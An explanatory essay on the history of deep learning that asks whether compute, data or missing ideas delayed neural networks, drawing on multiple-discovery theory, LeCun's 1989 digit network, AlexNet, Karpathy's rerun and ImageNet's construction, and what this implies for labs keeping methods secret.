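# Whether computing power and data decide when deep learning ideas become workable, and what that means for secrecy

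## What does it mean for an idea to be ripe?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programmers adjust a large network of simple numerical units until it does a task well, instead of writing out rules for the task. Chatbots, image recognition and machine translation all use it. Researchers proposed many of its central ideas decades before anyone got them to work. The usual explanation is that chips were too slow, collections of examples were too small, and the networks people could build were too small to show what the method could do. People who hold this view often add that laboratories with similar resources will reach the same results at about the same time, and some conclude that a developer gains little by keeping its methods secret.

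An idea is ripe, as the term is used here, when existing hardware, data and tools are good enough that a competent team that tries it will succeed. Strong demand for a result doesn't make an idea ripe. Seventeenth-century navigators, for example, needed a way to find longitude at sea, and a good theory of the moon's motion promised one. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on the sociologist Robert Merton, recounts that Isaac Newton's treatment of the moon depended on the mechanics of his *Principia*, and that even then the accuracy of astronomical measurements limited it. In deep learning, the scarce requirements are computing power and data.

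### Why training takes compute and data

A neural network consists of many small units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, combines the results and passes an output on to other units. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* uses the standard beginner's example, a network that reads handwritten digits. The network takes in the brightness of every pixel and produces ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The probabilities it produces for a given picture depend on its weights.

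Training is the search for good weights. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses. The training program feeds in a picture of a 2, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would raise the probability the network assigns to "2", and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. Then it does the same with the next picture. After thousands of examples (trillions for the biggest systems), the network usually gets new pictures right too, even though nobody specified what a 2 looks like.

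All this nudging is arithmetic, and there is a great deal of it. Compute is the general word for the computing power that goes into training, testing or running a model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of them. (Confusingly, people also write FLOPS for operations *per second*, which measures the speed of a chip.) For language models there is a handy rule of thumb:

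training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word fragments in the training text

About two of the six operations produce the answer, and about four compute the corrections. Training a model with one billion weights on 20 billion fragments of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Making both the model and the text ten times larger multiplies the FLOP required by a hundred.

Data matters separately from compute. A network with millions of weights can more or less memorise a small set of examples and then do badly on anything new. So a bigger network usually needs more examples, and training on them takes more compute. This makes it hard to tell whether an old experiment failed for lack of data or lack of compute.

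### Multiple discovery

The idea that discoveries arrive when their time has come is much older than computers. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, was the first systematic treatment of it. It lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently, including the calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). Ogburn and Thomas thought that inventions depended mostly on the existing stock of knowledge and tools. They asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010).

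Sociologists of science call it multiple discovery when two or more parties independently make the same finding at about the same time. Merton took the idea furthest in a 1961 paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, which proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that those with a single discoverer are the ones that need special explanation. One of his more plausible arguments, according to the historian John Hedley Brooke, is that scientists worry a great deal about priority, which suggests that they expect somebody else to get there soon and that many lone discoverers just got there before the others. That may well be right, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to test, because even a discovery with a single discoverer counts in its favour if others might have been close behind.

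Lists of examples can't show how common independent discovery is. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy looked for studies that count all the ideas in a field, not just the famous ones. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project, from which Clancy estimates a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in one database, 2.9% of proteins involved independent discovery. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented first imply a far lower rate, around 0.02% of applications.

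Clancy reports that proteins that looked valuable in advance, by contrast, drew many more groups, and that the most popular cluster of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. He also roughly estimates how likely an idea is to remain unpublished if its discoverer gives up. If the chance that someone else publishes it is *p* each year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That is between 54% and 67% if *p* is 2–3%, but only 12% if *p* is 10%. So whether an idea has a backup discoverer depends heavily on how many people can see beforehand that it is valuable.

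The main problem with all such lists is that two discoveries counted as the same often differ in substance. Ogburn and Thomas credit both Scheele and Priestley with discovering oxygen in 1774. But Priestley, as Thomas Kuhn stressed in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, thought the gas was "dephlogisticated air", a concept from a theory of burning that oxygen helped to discredit. Kuhn also treated the conservation of energy as a simultaneous discovery by a dozen people, but Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, ask whether they all discovered the same thing. James Joule held that heat literally turned into motion. Michael Faraday accepted that force was conserved but denied that one force could become another. William Grove spoke of the "correlation" of forces, and nobody used the word energy for the conserved quantity until late in this history. These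 ideas look like one discovery in hindsight partly because later physicists merged them.

Two AI laboratories that report similar scores on a test may have found the same method, or they may have found different methods at very different costs.

### One claim or three?

The explanation of deep learning's history by compute and data is really three claims, and they need separate evidence.

1. Somebody proposed the idea early.
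2. It failed at the time because compute, data or the size of the network fell short, and not because the idea itself was incomplete.
3. When rivals' resources crossed the necessary threshold together, the rivals succeeded together.

People tend to argue for the first two and assume the third, which doesn't follow from them. An idea can be forty years old and have failed only for lack of chips, and there may still be only one laboratory that gets it to work once the chips arrive. Ripeness guarantees that a competent team will succeed if it tries, but not that anyone will try, or that a team that has tried will understand what it has.

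An example with invented numbers shows how much the outcome can depend on whether laboratories try a ripe idea and see its promise. Suppose five laboratories have enough compute for the idea, and one has just made it work. Each of the other four independently has a 10% chance of trying it this year and, if it does, a 50% chance of seeing promise in the first rough results. Each then has a 5% chance of making the idea work, and the chance that none of the four does is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the chances of trying the idea and of seeing its promise were both 90%, with the same hardware and data, the chance that none of the four makes it work would fall to about 0.1%.

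In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton argued that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. He added that we rarely know how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody can say how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely. Retellings of his theory usually mention the tools but omit the number of investigators.

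For example, ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs, was open to researchers from 2009, but the winners of its contest in 2010 and 2011 did not use deep neural networks. The first entry that did came from a single team in Toronto and led to the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition.

An idea can go unrecognized even after somebody has tried it and published it. Ogburn and Thomas list Gregor Mendel's results on heredity, dated 1865, and their rediscovery by three botanists, dated 1900. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the pseudonymous writer gwern gives an example from deep learning. Residual networks, a design now in very wide use, appeared in the 1980s to no effect, and researchers reinvented them in 2015. In gwern's view, the field always had enough ideas but lacked a way to tell the good ones from the bad, because that took many failed trials and each trial cost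 too much.

If gwern is right, cheap compute both makes an idea work and lets people find out that it works. That partly closes the gap in the argument, but only for groups that use their compute on unpromising trials, and rivals with equal budgets may choose very differently.

### How rivals come to arrive together

Several laboratories may produce the same result within a few months, as happened with reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Such a cluster of results can arise in at least three ways, with quite different implications for secrecy, so it does not by itself prove that the idea was ripe and anyone would have found it.

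One explanation for simultaneous discovery is a shared trigger. Something changes for all the rivals, such as the price of chips or the release of a dataset, and each then takes the same step independently. Brian Potter, in an article excerpted by (Roughly) Daily (2025), argues that important problems attract many inventors, who converge because they draw on the same pool of technologies. A book can also be a trigger. Darwin and Wallace both recalled being influenced by Thomas Malthus's essay on population, which contained an ingredient of natural selection but not the theory.

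If a shared trigger is at work, successes should follow the date of the trigger, and groups should succeed roughly in the order they get the resources. Even isolated groups should succeed if they have the resources and training. Secrecy then achieves very little, because it protects the discoverer only until the next capable team tries. Merton's favourite evidence for this was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other scientists later made without his help. But his case doesn't show that rediscovery is quick, and a ten-year delay is worth about as much to a company as a permanent one.

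Another way is diffusion, the spread of an idea between groups through papers, hiring, conversation, products or theft. In this case the idea itself travels, and the rivals only look independent. Kuhn explained the conservation of energy by shared triggers, among them the period's interest in engines and in turning one natural force into another. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a July 2026 history of science meeting in Edinburgh, extends his 12 pioneers to 20 and reports that virtually all of them had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. A lot turns on the German doctor Julius Robert Mayer, who published in 1842. Bowler and Morus write that his work had little impact at the time, whereas according to *Kuhn Revisited* historians have underrated how widely people knew it. (Knowing of a paper is not the same as getting the idea from it, and *Kuhn Revisited* keeps a set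 of triggers too, if a different one from Kuhn's.)

If ideas spread by diffusion, a rival should catch up after a paper comes out or an engineer changes jobs, and a group without such contacts should stay behind even if it has plenty of compute. The copies should also share arbitrary details that independent inventors would have no reason to choose alike. Secrecy can then be very effective, for as long as the holder can keep these channels closed. Clancy describes two episodes in which politics closed them. During the First World War, the share of citations going to scientists on the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics grew further apart each year. Soviet and American mathematicians, cut off from each other for much of the Cold War, developed different specialities, and in 1990 one American found that Soviet colleagues had done a great deal of work on the kind of problem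 that had stumped him for 20 years. The wartime figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the war also gave each side new problems of its own. Still, if ideas simply ripened for everybody, the research in these episodes should have overlapped more than it did.

Rivals can also imitate a public success when the method stays secret and they learn only that something works. Those who had ignored the idea, or given it two people and a small budget, now know that it deserves a serious effort, and they redo the work themselves. In the invented example above, the announcement raises the chance of trying from 10% towards certainty. It also makes recognition more likely, because a team that knows the idea can work won't drop it after the first poor result.

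The successes should then come after the announcement, spaced by the time it takes to redo the work, with few or none before it. The followers should be the groups with enough compute and skill to rebuild the method from hints, whether or not they know anyone at the first laboratory. Hiding the method slows these groups but doesn't stop them. To keep them from starting, the discoverer would have to hide the success itself, which is difficult for anyone who wants to sell the result.

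Release dates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because several products could come out at about the same time under any of them. Better evidence is when each group began serious work, what it had heard by then, and whether groups with the same compute that hadn't heard about the result also reached it.

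## Did early neural networks fail only because computers were too slow?

Engineers have tried to make machines read handwritten digits since about 1960, and each generation has used a neural network or a related method. Because they have attempted the same small task on better and better hardware, it is a good test of whether the old ideas failed for lack of compute or because the ideas were incomplete.

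### A digit reader made of resistors

Around 1960, telephone operators wrote down long-distance calls on paper tickets, and other staff copied the tickets onto punch cards for billing. Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, asked the engineer William Highleyman to build a machine that could read the tickets. *Dr. Bill's Doctoral Thesis* (Highleyman, 2017) describes how the machine worked.

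A scanner turned each digit into a grid of 12 × 12 ones and zeros. A digit was then a list of 144 numbers, or a point in a space with 144 dimensions. All the 2s should lie close together in this space, and all the 3s somewhere else. Highleyman put a flat boundary between each pair of digits (1 against 2, 1 against 3 and so on), which takes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 boundaries. The side on which a new digit falls depends on whether this sum is positive or negative:

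a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₄₄x₁₄₄

The x's are the ones and zeros from the scanner. Highleyman found the a's by adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the number of mistakes. In modern terms, this is a single layer of a neural network, with 45 units. Bell Labs had only one computer, with no spare time on it, so he designed the sums to run on electrical resistors.

Fifty people printed digits for him. He set the boundaries with half of the samples and tested them on the other half, and the machine got 73% right. That was too inaccurate for billing, and Bell Labs ended the project.

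The computer scientist Benjamin Recht, whose comments gwern has collected, credits Highleyman with several ideas that machine learning now depends on, and thinks the computing of 1959 was inadequate for them. (The handwriting samples date from 1959, and the *‘Highleyman’s AI’ directory* on gwern's website dates the thesis to 1961.) Highleyman's recollection only partly supports Recht's view. He recalls that Bell Labs stopped because it decided the method was wrong for hand-printed numbers, and he blames both a lack of computer resources and a lack of reliable algorithms.

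The shortage of handwriting samples may have been a bigger problem than either. Recht puts the collection at 1,800 characters, 36 from each of the fifty people, presumably one of every digit and letter. Highleyman would then have had about 25 examples of each digit. Each boundary had 145 adjustable numbers and only about 50 examples to separate. With that much freedom, a boundary can nearly always separate its examples perfectly, partly by relying on quirks of the particular writers, and then do badly on new examples. A faster computer would have found such a boundary sooner without improving it.

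### A network that worked, on a small task

Networks with several layers can do much more than draw flat boundaries, but nobody in the 1960s knew an efficient way to train them. As Understanding AI explains, changing a weight in the middle of such a network has complicated effects on its output. Backpropagation solves this problem. The training program first works out how each weight in the last layer should change, then uses the chain rule from calculus to compute the corrections for the layer before, and so on back to the input. More than one person invented the method, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular.

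So at least one of the missing pieces was an idea. gwern doubts that having it in the 1950s would have made much difference, because there was so little to use it on. That is surely right for photographs but less obvious for digits, because Highleyman's machine already had 45 × 145 = 6,525 adjustable numbers, and the multi-layer network that succeeded at Bell Labs in 1989 had only 9,760 weights.

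Yann LeCun's group built that network and trained it on 7,291 greyscale images of digits from American postcodes, each 16 × 16 pixels (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*). Training took three days on a Sun workstation. The network was convolutional, which means that it applied the same small patch of weights at every position in the image. If it learned to detect a diagonal stroke in one corner, it could detect one anywhere. Reusing weights this way greatly reduces their number, and a network with fewer weights needs fewer examples.

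The network misclassified 102 of 2,007 digits outside its training set, an error rate of 5%. In a companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, the group reduced the error rate to 1% by having the network reject about 9% of the digits. That suits a post office, where a clerk can read the rejected digits. LeCun and colleagues found many ambiguous or mislabeled digits in both the training and test sets, so a perfect score was not achievable.

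By the mid-1990s banks were using LeCun's technology to read cheques, and at one point it read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States, so it is a bit misleading to say that early neural networks failed. They worked where the images were small and somebody had gathered enough labelled examples. The datasets that Bell Labs built with the US Postal Service were central to its networks, according to *Bell Labs and the neural network, 1986–1996*, a history of the group. Neural networks did badly on larger and more complex images, and some researchers moved on.

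Several people who tried neural networks in those years blame the computers. Liu's *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* quotes the AI researcher Peter Norvig as saying that he gave up on them in the 1980s for lack of computing power, which he considers the biggest difference between then and now. Danny Hillis, who co-founded the highly parallel computer company Thinking Machines in 1983, recalls in Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong* that people tried neural networks on its machines, which were "thousands of times too slow". He then puts the factor at a thousand, or maybe a million, so his estimate is very rough.

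These are the memories of people who know how things turned out. At the time, they couldn't tell whether an idea was bad or their machine was just too small. Liu also reproduces a 1981 interview in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky explains why he dropped his early plan for a self-organising network. He decided that either the idea was bad or it needed thousands or millions of neurons, which would have required a machine he couldn't afford.

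### Training on graphics chips

Researchers could start to settle the question once they had graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips were designed for video games and do many small calculations at the same time, while an ordinary processor does them more or less one after another. GPUs happened to suit neural networks, because training one consists of many small calculations that can run at the same time. Researchers now call such lucky matches between an idea and the available chips the hardware lottery.

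Until 2007, anyone who wanted to use a GPU for something other than graphics had to express the problem as graphics operations. That year the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its GPUs in a fairly ordinary language. Within about three years, groups at Stanford, in Toronto and in Lugano were all training neural networks on Nvidia cards. The timing is consistent with CUDA having prompted all three, but the groups also read each other's papers and may have influenced one another.

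Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, wanted to train a network with 100 million weights, when published networks of the same kind had between 1.6 and 3.8 million. Training would have taken several weeks on an ordinary processor, but it took about a day on a single GPU. Larger layers sped up more. For a layer with 45 million weights, a million examples took 29 minutes instead of nearly 35 hours, about 70 times faster, while the smallest layer they tried ran only 13 times faster. They also had to reorganise the work to suit the GPU. Multiplying two large tables of numbers on it took 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5% of that time was spent on multiplication and the rest on moving the numbers to and from the card, so they kept all the weights on the card throughout.

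However, Raina and colleagues trained deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled examples, rather than using plain backpropagation. Many researchers then believed that deep networks needed some such trick, because in plain backpropagation the corrections tend to shrink exponentially as they travel back through the layers. If each layer passed on 30% of the correction, the first of ten layers would receive 0.3⁹, or about 0.002%, of the last layer's correction. So in 2009 it was still unclear whether deep networks needed a new idea or just longer training.

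Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They trained the simplest kind of multi-layer network, without convolution, using standard backpropagation on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. Their networks had two to nine hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) and up to 12 million weights. The best one misclassified 35 of the test digits (0.35%) after training for 114.5 hours on one GPU. An ordinary processor was about 40 times slower, so the same run would have taken about six months.

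The record matters because an old, simple method had matched much more elaborate ones, including the layer-by-layer training that many researchers had thought necessary. It may not show that the old method was better, since the previous best method had made 39 mistakes and a difference of four digits in 10,000 could easily be luck. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reduced the error rate to 0.31% by combining several of these networks (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, 2011).

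Their result did depend on one newer idea. Before every pass through the training set, their program rotated, stretched and warped each image, so the network was hardly ever trained on the same image twice. The warping, which imitates the wobble of a writer's hand, comes from a 2003 paper by Patrice Simard and others. The altered images let a network with 12 million weights learn from 60,000 digits without simply memorising them. Adding more layers did not always help. The network with nine hidden layers made 44 mistakes, more than the best network, which had five hidden layers.

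### AlexNet

In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet learned to classify photographs, as LeCun's had learned to classify digits. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the 2012 paper) describes the network, which had eight layers, 650,000 units and 60 million weights. It learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from 1.2 million labelled examples, which it went through about 90 times. Training took five to six days on two gaming GPUs with 3 gigabytes of memory each.

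The ImageNet contest usually measured programs by their top-5 error rate, the share of pictures for which the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. In 2012 the Toronto team scored 15.3%, and the runner-up scored 26.2%. The Toronto team got its result by averaging the predictions of seven networks. A single network scored 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

Understanding AI points out that LeCun's networks of the 1990s had much the same architecture as AlexNet but a thousandth of the weights (60,000 in a 1998 paper). That comparison understates how much training methods had changed. Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the effect of several of the newer methods, mostly on the stricter top-1 error rate, which counts only a program's first guess.

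| Method | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Rectified linear units (ReLUs): each unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones on unchanged, in place of an S-shaped curve | A small test network reached the same training error six times faster |
| Spreading a larger network over two GPUs | Top-1 error down 1.7 percentage points |
| Damping a unit's output when neighbouring ones are very active | Down 1.4 points |
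| Averaging the answers for ten crops of each test picture | Down 1.5 points |
| Random changes to the colours of training pictures | Down more than 1 point |
| Overlapping the regions that the network summarises | Down 0.4 points |

The measured gains in accuracy total about six points, if they can simply be added. AlexNet beat the best published result on the 2010 version of the contest by 8.2 points (37.5% error against 45.7%), so it might have won without any of these gains. But it did need some of the other new methods. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they couldn't have experimented with such large networks using the older S-shaped units. They also needed random crops and mirror images of the training pictures, as well as dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that no unit can depend on any other particular unit. The network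 largely memorised its training set if either the altered pictures or dropout was missing.

How much more compute did AlexNet take than the digit reader of 1989? The sizes of its layers imply about 720 million multiplications per picture, against about 64,000 per digit for LeCun's network. The rule of thumb for language models works here too, with multiplications in place of weights, because a convolutional network uses the same weight many times per picture:

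1989: 6 × 64,000 × 7,291 digits × 23 passes ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

2012: 6 × 720 million × 1.2 million pictures × 90 passes ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is about seven million times as much. LeCun's workstation would have needed some 60,000 years for it, and a machine a thousand times faster would have needed 60. So AlexNet in its 2012 form had to wait for faster chips. It also had to wait for a dataset of labelled photographs, which Krizhevsky and colleagues call the "essential missing ingredient" in their epilogue.

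### Rerunning the 1989 network

Between 1989 and 2012 the chips, the data, the size of the networks and the training methods all changed, so comparing the two networks can't show how much each contributed. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to separate them. He rebuilt LeCun's network from the description in the 1989 paper, then improved it step by step with methods developed since. The training that had once taken three days took 90 seconds on his laptop, even without its graphics chip.

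The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits to 16 × 16 pixels and drew 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing, as in the original. His rebuilt network made 82 mistakes on the test digits, an error rate of 4.09%. In the first five rows below, each version keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Version of the network | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| 1989 design, rebuilt | 82 |
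| with a modern loss function | 87 |
| with a modern optimiser | 72 |
| with shifted training images | 43 |
| with dropout and ReLUs | 32 |
| 1989 design with seven times the data | 54 |
| All the changes and seven times the data | 24 |

**The loss function** is the formula that scores how wrong an answer is, and training tries to make the score as low as possible. LeCun's network had ten outputs, one per digit, each squeezed into the range from −1 to +1 by an S-shaped curve (the function tanh). The right digit's output should be +1 and the others −1, and the loss was the squared distance from these targets. If an output is *y* and its target is *t*, the correction that backpropagation sends back is proportional to

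(y − t)(1 − y²)

The second factor makes the correction tiny for the worst mistakes. If the network is confidently wrong, with *y* = 0.99 where it should be −1, the correction is only 1.99 × 0.02, or about 0.04. Karpathy replaced this loss with the one that is now standard, which turns the outputs into probabilities and takes −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the right digit. The correction for that digit's output is then proportional to 1 − *p*, which is close to 1 when the network is confidently wrong. With this change, mistakes on the training digits fell from 45 to none, but mistakes on the test digits rose slightly because the network had memorised its training set.

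**The optimiser** is the rule that turns corrections into changes to the weights. Karpathy switched to AdamW, which sets a suitable step size for each weight. It also pulls all weights slightly towards zero, which makes memorising harder. The switch brought the count to 72.

Karpathy shifted the training images by up to one pixel in any direction, a mild version of what Cireşan and colleagues did. Because this works like a larger training set, he also raised the number of passes from 23 to 60. This step helped the most and reduced the mistakes to 43. When he tried the extra passes without the shifts, he found no substantial improvement.

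Karpathy then added dropout just before the layer with the most weights, switched to ReLUs, and increased training to 80 passes. The network now made 32 mistakes, an error rate of 1.59%. Modern methods had now removed about 60% of the errors without any additional images, and the finished network would have run as fast as before. Karpathy estimates that training would have taken nearly four times as long, or almost twelve days in 1989 instead of three.

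More data also helped without modern methods, but using it took more compute than the table suggests. With 50,000 training digits, the network made 54 mistakes. Karpathy trained this version for 100 passes, which meant showing it a digit 5 million times, compared with 168,000 in the baseline. This took 30 times as much compute and would have kept LeCun's workstation busy for three months, not counting the cost of labelling the digits.

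Karpathy concluded that computing power set the final limit mainly because he ran out of other things to try. A few more modern techniques gave no substantial improvement. He built a small vision transformer, a much newer design, with about the same number of weights and the same compute, but it could not match the convolutional network. Many other later inventions, such as residual networks, mostly serve to keep very large networks stable during training and don't help one with 9,760 weights. The remaining option was to make the network bigger, and no computer in 1989 could handle that.

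That is one person's experience with a few experiments, and another researcher might have gotten better results. But the results on MNIST support the same conclusion. Cireşan and colleagues' best network had over a thousand times as many weights as Karpathy's and an error rate of 0.35%, although it also used sharper images and far more varied training data.

The rerun has other weaknesses. Karpathy had to guess how some of the layers connect, because the 1989 paper does not explain it, and he used a simpler optimiser than the original. His baseline made 20 fewer test mistakes than LeCun's network, as large a difference as some of his changes made. With 2,007 test digits, a change from 82 mistakes to 87 or 72 could be chance, though a drop from 82 to 32 could not. He could also see the test results while choosing what to try next. Researchers in the field spent many years testing their ideas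 on handwritten digits, so the methods he imported may do better on this task than on others that researchers cared about in 1989, such as recognising speech.

### Cheap ideas that nobody had found

Even with those reservations, the rerun is evidence against the view that neural networks lacked only compute. Every one of the changes that cut the mistakes from 82 to 32 would have run on LeCun's workstation in under two weeks. The new loss function is a different formula on the last layer, a ReLU is simpler to compute than the curve it replaced, and shifting an image by one pixel takes almost no computation. Yet in 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues described dropout as a recent invention and cited a 2010 paper for ReLUs. For about twenty years, anyone who thought of a better method for this task could have used it.

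gwern's point about the cost of failed trials is a reply to this. With the right techniques, he argues, researchers could have produced impressive demonstrations on the supercomputers of earlier decades, and the demonstrations would have justified spending more. But nobody would pay for the failures it took to find those techniques. He thinks the deep learning boom looked sudden because people had to wait until failures were nearly free.

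Training the 1989 network took three days, so a workstation could do about 120 runs a year. Karpathy's laptop can do that many in three hours. A researcher in 1989 who already had a list of the five changes (loss function, optimiser, shifts, dropout and ReLUs) would have needed about a year on one machine to try all 2⁵ = 32 combinations, at up to twelve days each. But no such list existed. The five good ideas were mixed with dozens of bad ones, and each bad one would have needed several runs at different settings before anyone could safely reject it.

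A researcher who tried one change at a time would also have made mistakes. The better loss function, by itself, made the test result slightly worse. ReLUs by themselves gave no substantial gain, and shifted images need more than twice as many passes. Someone who could afford only a few runs would quite reasonably have dropped at least two of the five ideas. (Cheap runs help here because they let people test ideas in combination, and repeat a test when the result might be chance.)

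This is a good argument, but one can say of any idea that arrived late that people had not yet run enough trials. It would be more convincing if the good ideas had appeared soon after trials became quick to run, and for small networks they did not. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that computing power per euro grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At that pace, LeCun's three-day run would have taken well under an hour by 1999. Karpathy's own speed-up of 3,000 times in 33 years implies slower growth, about a factor of 11 per decade, but even then the run would have taken only six or seven hours. A patient student could have done hundreds of such runs during the 2000s. Slow trials therefore explain the first ten years of delay much better than the second ten.

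By then hardly anyone was looking, and gwern has an explanation for this too. When compute and data are scarce, the easiest way to get a better result is to build human knowledge into the program. Highleyman did this in his second attempt at Bell Labs, when he and a colleague broke each digit into loops, cusps and lines. It worked better than his first attempt, but still not well enough to sell. General methods that learn everything from examples look worst under these conditions, so they attract little money and few people, and they continue to look bad. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that, around the time of their success, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and others because it used neural networks, and the reviewers thought it therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

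Slow computers helped create that attitude by causing many of the disappointing results behind it. But it lasted for years after computers had improved. Someone who ignored it in 2005 could have found several of Karpathy's improvements on an ordinary desktop computer, with very little competition.

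## Did datasets matter more than algorithms?

AlexNet appeared more than twenty years after LeCun's first convolutional network but only three years after ImageNet. In an essay for the website Edge, *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that this pattern is typical. He worked out how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of six famous AI successes.

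| Success | Main algorithm | Age (years) | Main dataset | Age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994: human-level speech recognition | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005: Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion words from Google's web and news pages | 0 |
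| 2011: Watson wins *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources | 1 |
| 2014: GoogLeNet recognises objects almost as well as people | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| 2015: DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games | Q-learning | 23 | A collection of over 50 Atari games | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

The algorithms' ages add up to 109 years and the datasets' to 16, so the averages are correct. Wissner-Gross inferred that a lack of data may have delayed these successes. He thought that the algorithms for the next breakthroughs are often already in the literature, and that work on good datasets might produce those breakthroughs roughly ten times sooner.

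### Problems with the comparison

The result depends heavily on how one dates the algorithms and datasets. Wissner-Gross dates each algorithm from its first publication, but he counts Watson's documents as one year old because IBM used copies updated the year before, even though Wikipedia, one of the sources, began in 2001. If we also date GoogLeNet's methods by their recent additions, they are no older than ImageNet, because they include ReLUs (2010) and dropout (2012). All six algorithms date from 1983 to 1992, so the long lags mostly reflect how late the successes came.

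Data was probably not the obstacle in two of the cases. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions per second, and its collection of grandmaster games mainly helped it choose sensible openings. The Atari collection contains games rather than examples. DeepMind's program made its own examples by playing them, so the supply depended on how much computing DeepMind was willing to pay for.

Eighteen years is also a long time in computing. At the growth rate implied by Karpathy's rerun, computers become 75 times faster over that period. At the rates that Cireşan and colleagues estimated, a euro buys between 4,000 and 250,000 times as much compute. A lack of compute could therefore have held back any of the six algorithms. The hardware would probably have looked as new as the data if Wissner-Gross had dated it too. For example, Nvidia released CUDA only five years before AlexNet.

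He also looked only at successes. To test whether new datasets bring breakthroughs, he would also have had to count the datasets that brought none. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues mention one possible example, a 2008 collection of 80 million tiny pictures from the internet. Nobody had checked its labels by hand, and it did not lead to a boom like the one in 2012.

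A short gap between a dataset and a success can even mean that people already expected the success. Labelled data is expensive, so people tend to collect it once they expect some method to make good use of it. Suppose faster chips make a translation method promising in 2003, and a company then spends two years gathering text for it. The dataset will be new when the method succeeds, even though slow chips had delayed the method.

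### How ImageNet came about

This last objection doesn't apply to ImageNet, because Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who started it, was hardly thinking about neural networks. As a student, she had built a collection of 9,000 pictures in 101 categories and noticed that vision programs of all kinds did better with more varied examples. In 2007 she decided to cover nearly every kind of object people commonly encounter. According to Understanding AI, a mentor told her she had taken the idea way too far.

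Li took her categories from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. According to Princeton Engineering, she heard about it from Christiane Fellbaum, who had spent the previous 20 years helping to build it. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) report in *ImageNet* that they sent the name of each category to several image search engines. Only about 10% of the results showed the right thing, so they needed over 10,000 candidate images per category to get 500 to 1,000 good ones. To find that many, they added broader terms (searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

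People then had to look at the candidate pictures. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take Princeton undergraduates more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for very small paid tasks, cut the time to about two years. Some 49,000 workers in 167 countries went through more than 160 million pictures.

The workers made mistakes and often disagreed, so several of them voted on each picture. Deng and colleagues first collected at least ten votes on each picture in a sample from every category, to estimate how reliable the votes were. When two workers both said yes to "cat", the picture was 97% likely to show one, but when two said yes to "Burmese cat", the likelihood was only 83%. Their program therefore collected more votes per picture in the harder categories. In a check of 80 categories, 99.7% of the pictures were correctly labeled.

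ImageNet needed a web full of photographs, image search engines and a cheap way to hire thousands of people for a few seconds each. Building it in 1995 would have been close to impossible. So datasets, too, become workable only when the tools they depend on exist. Even after these tools existed, only one group is known to have built a collection like this, and that group nearly ran out of money.

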